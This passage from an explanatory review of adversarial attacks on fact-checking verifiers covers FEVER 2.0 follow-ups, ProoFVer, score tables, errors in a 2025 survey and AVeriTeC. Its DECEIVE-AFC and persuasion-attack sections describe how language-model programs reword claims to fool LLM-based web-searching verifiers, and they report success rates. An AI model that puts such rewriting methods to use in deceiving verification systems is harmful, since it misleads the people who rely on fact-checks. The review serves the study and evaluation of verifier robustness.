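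When Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay fixed the amount of training data at 100,000 examples, accuracy on the contest's claims rose with the share that came from VitaminC, so VitaminC's size doesn't explain the improvement. Practice with numbers may have helped. About half of the claims that annotators wrote from real edits concern changing quantities, often with phrases such as "more than", and the contest's claims included many altered dates and comparisons of areas.

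### A verifier that writes proofs

*ProoFVer* (2021) describes a verifier that matches parts of a claim with parts of the evidence and decides how each pair is related, for instance whether the two parts mean the same thing or contradict each other. A fixed procedure then turns these relations into a label. One claim is that Prague Castle "feeds" over 1.8 million visitors a year, but according to the evidence it attracts that many. ProoFVer matched the castle, the number and the visitors, but classified "feeds" as unrelated to "attracting" and correctly labelled the claim NotEnoughInfo.

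ProoFVer labelled 82.79% of the 766 contest claims correctly, about two claims more than the best VitaminC result. That difference is too small to be meaningful, and ProoFVer had the advantage of fine-tuning on 2,100 other claims from the contest's organisers and participants.

Those 2,100 claims were separate from the test claims, but some were probably very similar to them, because CUNLP and the organisers both used programs that made several versions of the same original. A model could have trained on one version and been tested on another. It could also have learned a breaker's labelling mistakes, which would raise its score without making it better at checking facts.

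One of ProoFVer's published errors involves negation, which also caused errors in the 2019 verifiers. The claim was that the television series *Psych* is "neither a drama nor comedy", while the evidence describes it as a comedy drama. ProoFVer found two contradictions, one for each half of the claim, and treated them as cancelling out, so it labelled the claim Supported instead of Refuted.

### Learning from attacks without forgetting

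Fine-tuning on unusual claims can make a model worse at ordinary ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Thorne and Vlachos studied ways to limit it when training verifiers to resist misleading cues. One method penalises large changes to the model's weights during fine-tuning.

ProoFVer's developers tested for such a penalty using paired claims that Schuster and colleagues designed in 2019 so that the wording gave no clue to the label. The trade-off is clearest in KGAT, an older verifier.

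| KGAT's training | Accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims (%) | Accuracy on the paired claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.02 | 65.73 |
| Then fine-tuned on paired claims | 76.67 | 84.94 |
| Fine-tuned with the penalty | 79.93 | 73.34 |

The penalty recovered about a third of the accuracy that KGAT had lost on ordinary claims, but erased 60% of KGAT's gain on the paired claims. ProoFVer lost less than three points on ordinary claims even without the penalty. Its developers also used the penalty when they fine-tuned it on the contest's claims. They report only the final score on those claims, so the gain from this fine-tuning is unknown.

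### The scores side by side

The table includes CUNLP's verifier and Pavlíček and colleagues' 2026 experiment with the language model Qwen 3.5. All scores are label accuracy.

| Verifier | Training data | Contest claims tested | Evidence | Right label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUNLP, original | FEVER | 1,174, all labels | Retrieved | 44.04 |
| CUNLP, repaired | FEVER | 1,174, all labels | Retrieved | 48.13 |
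| ALBERT, smaller model | FEVER | 766, no NotEnoughInfo | Supplied | 62.01 |
| ALBERT, smaller model | VitaminC | 766, no NotEnoughInfo | Supplied | 71.41 |
| ALBERT, larger model | FEVER | 766, no NotEnoughInfo | Supplied | 72.58 |
| ALBERT, larger model | VitaminC and FEVER | 766, no NotEnoughInfo | Supplied | 80.94 |
| ALBERT, larger model | VitaminC | 766, no NotEnoughInfo | Supplied | 82.51 |
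| ProoFVer | FEVER, paired claims and other contest claims | 766, no NotEnoughInfo | Probably supplied | 82.79 |
| Qwen 3.5 | General language model | 93, all labels | Retrieved from 52 passages | 74 |
| Qwen 3.5 | General language model | 93, all labels | Retrieved from all of Wikipedia | 57 |

The rise from 48% to over 80% doesn't measure progress since 2019, because CUNLP had to find its evidence and handle a third label. A rough calculation shows how much retrieval matters. If a verifier found complete evidence as often as CUNLP's repaired one (63.28%) and then judged as accurately as the best ALBERT model, it would succeed on

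$$0.6328 \times 0.8251 \approx 52\%$$

of Supported and Refuted claims under the FEVER score. The true figure could be higher if claims with easily found evidence are also easier to judge, or lower if irrelevant search results confuse the model.

Qwen's results are consistent with this. When it had to search all of Wikipedia, it scored nine points higher than CUNLP's repaired verifier, but the margin of error is about ten points because there were so few claims. On Supported and Refuted claims, its accuracy was 73%, about the same as that of the larger ALBERT model trained on FEVER and given the evidence. Its overall score was low because it got most of the NotEnoughInfo claims wrong.

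Label accuracy doesn't show whether Qwen found the evidence, since a language model can also recognise a true claim from memory. This version of Qwen 3.5 has 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The strongest models of 2026 may do far better, but they have no published scores on these claims.

### The contest in a 2025 survey

The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 38 ways to attack a verifier through the claim, and 16 of them come from FEVER 2.0's breakers and organisers. One of the 16, Kim and Allan's NotEnoughInfo claims, hardly counts as an attack because they added those claims only to balance their labels.

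The survey reproduces the official potency scores correctly, but several of its other statements conflict with the original accounts.

| Statement in the survey | Original accounts |
|---|---|
| The 1,174 released claims include 1,000 from the organisers | The organisers' 1,000 claims were split between the two halves, with 498 in the hidden set |
| SubsetNum claims were all Supported | Half were Supported and half Refuted |
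| Hidey and colleagues found that verifiers mislabelled over 80% of SubsetNum claims | The figure is right, but it comes from the official contest report |

The survey's text also mistakenly reports zero for TMLab's generated claims. That is the figure for the team's paraphrases, and the survey's results table gives the correct figure for the generated claims.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues found defences against only 10 of the 38 claim attacks. That count is generous because it includes CUNLP's repair as a defence against multi-hop temporal claims, even though the repaired verifier still scored zero on them. Elsewhere, they describe these claims and SubsetNum as unsolved.

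Retrieval has improved somewhat. According to Liu and colleagues, AdMIRaL, a 2022 system, found evidence for CUNLP's attacks much more successfully than earlier systems. It searches in steps and stops once it has enough evidence to complete a proof. Liu and colleagues also describe CrossAug, a 2021 method that creates extra training examples by altering claims and evidence, but they report its results only for the paired claims by Schuster and colleagues.

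### Attacks on verifiers that search the web

Newer verifiers use large language models to write search queries, read the results and explain their verdicts. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacked three such verifiers by rewording real claims. Its 1,642 test claims came from MOCHEG, a fact-checking dataset, and were almost evenly divided between true and false.

The attack used several programs built on language models. One rewrote a claim, another checked whether the new version fooled a stand-in verifier, and a third selected what to try next. Some rewrites made the claim harder to search for, some made it harder to reason about, and others turned a simple claim into one that takes several steps to check, much as CUNLP had done by hand. The attackers refined the claims against the stand-in, then tested them on the three target verifiers.

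| Verifier | Accuracy on original claims (%) | Accuracy on rewritten claims (%) | Valid attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5 | 61.9 | 19.5 |
| LEMMA | 66.1 | 51.1 | 18.8 |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 53.7 | 31.4 |

The paper's summary highlights the largest of the three falls, from 78.7% to 53.7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so DEFAME and LEMMA did little better than chance on the rewritten claims. Simpler attacks that misspelled words or replaced characters lowered DEFAME's accuracy by at most eight points.

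As in FEVER 2.0, the attackers had to show that their claims were sound. While the programs refined a claim, automatic tests checked that it still meant nearly the same as the original. The final evaluation used looser limits, and people judged the borderline cases for meaning and readability.

With these checks, 42.1% of the rewritten claims changed the stand-in verifier's verdict, and 36.6% both changed it and passed the final checks. When Ou and colleagues switched off the meaning check during refinement, slightly more claims changed the verdict (43.3%), but only 23.1% also passed the final checks. Automatic tests can still miss subtle changes in meaning, as Cen and colleagues found with similar filters.

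The stand-in, a version of GPT-4o with web search, scored 90.5% on the original claims, partly because it often found published fact-checks of those claims. Web search would cause the same problem with the contest's old data. GPT-4o is also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the experiment doesn't show how easily those models would fail.

Another experiment shows how much an attacker gains by choosing among several versions of a claim. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) tested persuasive rewrites of ordinary FEVER claims on three language models that had the correct evidence. In the "blind" setting, accuracy fell by at most 17.9 points. When a claim counted as broken if any of its rewrites succeeded, accuracy fell to between 12.7% and 16.4%. FEVER 2.0's breakers had a weaker form of this advantage because they could use the sandbox to find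 the kinds of claim that worked.

### What later FEVER contests kept

The 2021 contest, FEVEROUS, added tables to the Wikipedia evidence. By 2024 the organisers had moved to claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, with evidence from the wider web. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, which used 1,000 new claims. The organisers chose recent claims partly so that language models would be less likely to have seen them in training.

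The 2025 contest also required each verifier to run on a single graphics processor with 23 GB of memory and take no more than a minute per claim on average. Verifiers could use only models the organisers could run themselves, which ruled out commercial services. As in FEVER 2.0, teams submitted working programs rather than answers.

The contest still gave no credit for a correct label without evidence, but it measured evidence differently. A language model split the recorded evidence into facts and checked how many of them the verifier's evidence covered. The label counted only if the verifier's evidence covered more than half of them. The best team scored 33.17% and the organisers' baseline scored 20.23%. These figures aren't comparable with FEVER scores or resilience, because the claims, labels and test of evidence were all different.

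The new rule required suitable evidence even for "Not Enough Evidence" answers, which closed the loophole that had probably helped Papelo in 2019. Only 4.2% of the new claims had that label, so a program that always gave this answer could score at most 4.2%, compared with about 33% on FEVER 2.0's claims. But 71.9% of the new claims were Refuted, so verifiers that tended to give that answer had an advantage, provided they returned adequate evidence.

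Claims about numbers were still difficult. The seven teams averaged 16% on them, compared with 30% on claims about events or properties. Incomplete records of evidence were also still a problem. When people compared a sample of the verifiers' evidence with the recorded evidence, they found that about 18% of the sample covered none of the same content. Akhtar and colleagues point out that such evidence can still be valid if it comes from different sources or makes a different argument.

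None of these later FEVER contests appears to have had a breaking phase, in which teams write claims to defeat each other's verifiers. However, the CheckThat! lab, part of a European series of evaluation contests called CLEF, held a 2024 contest on adversarial examples for systems that judge credibility.
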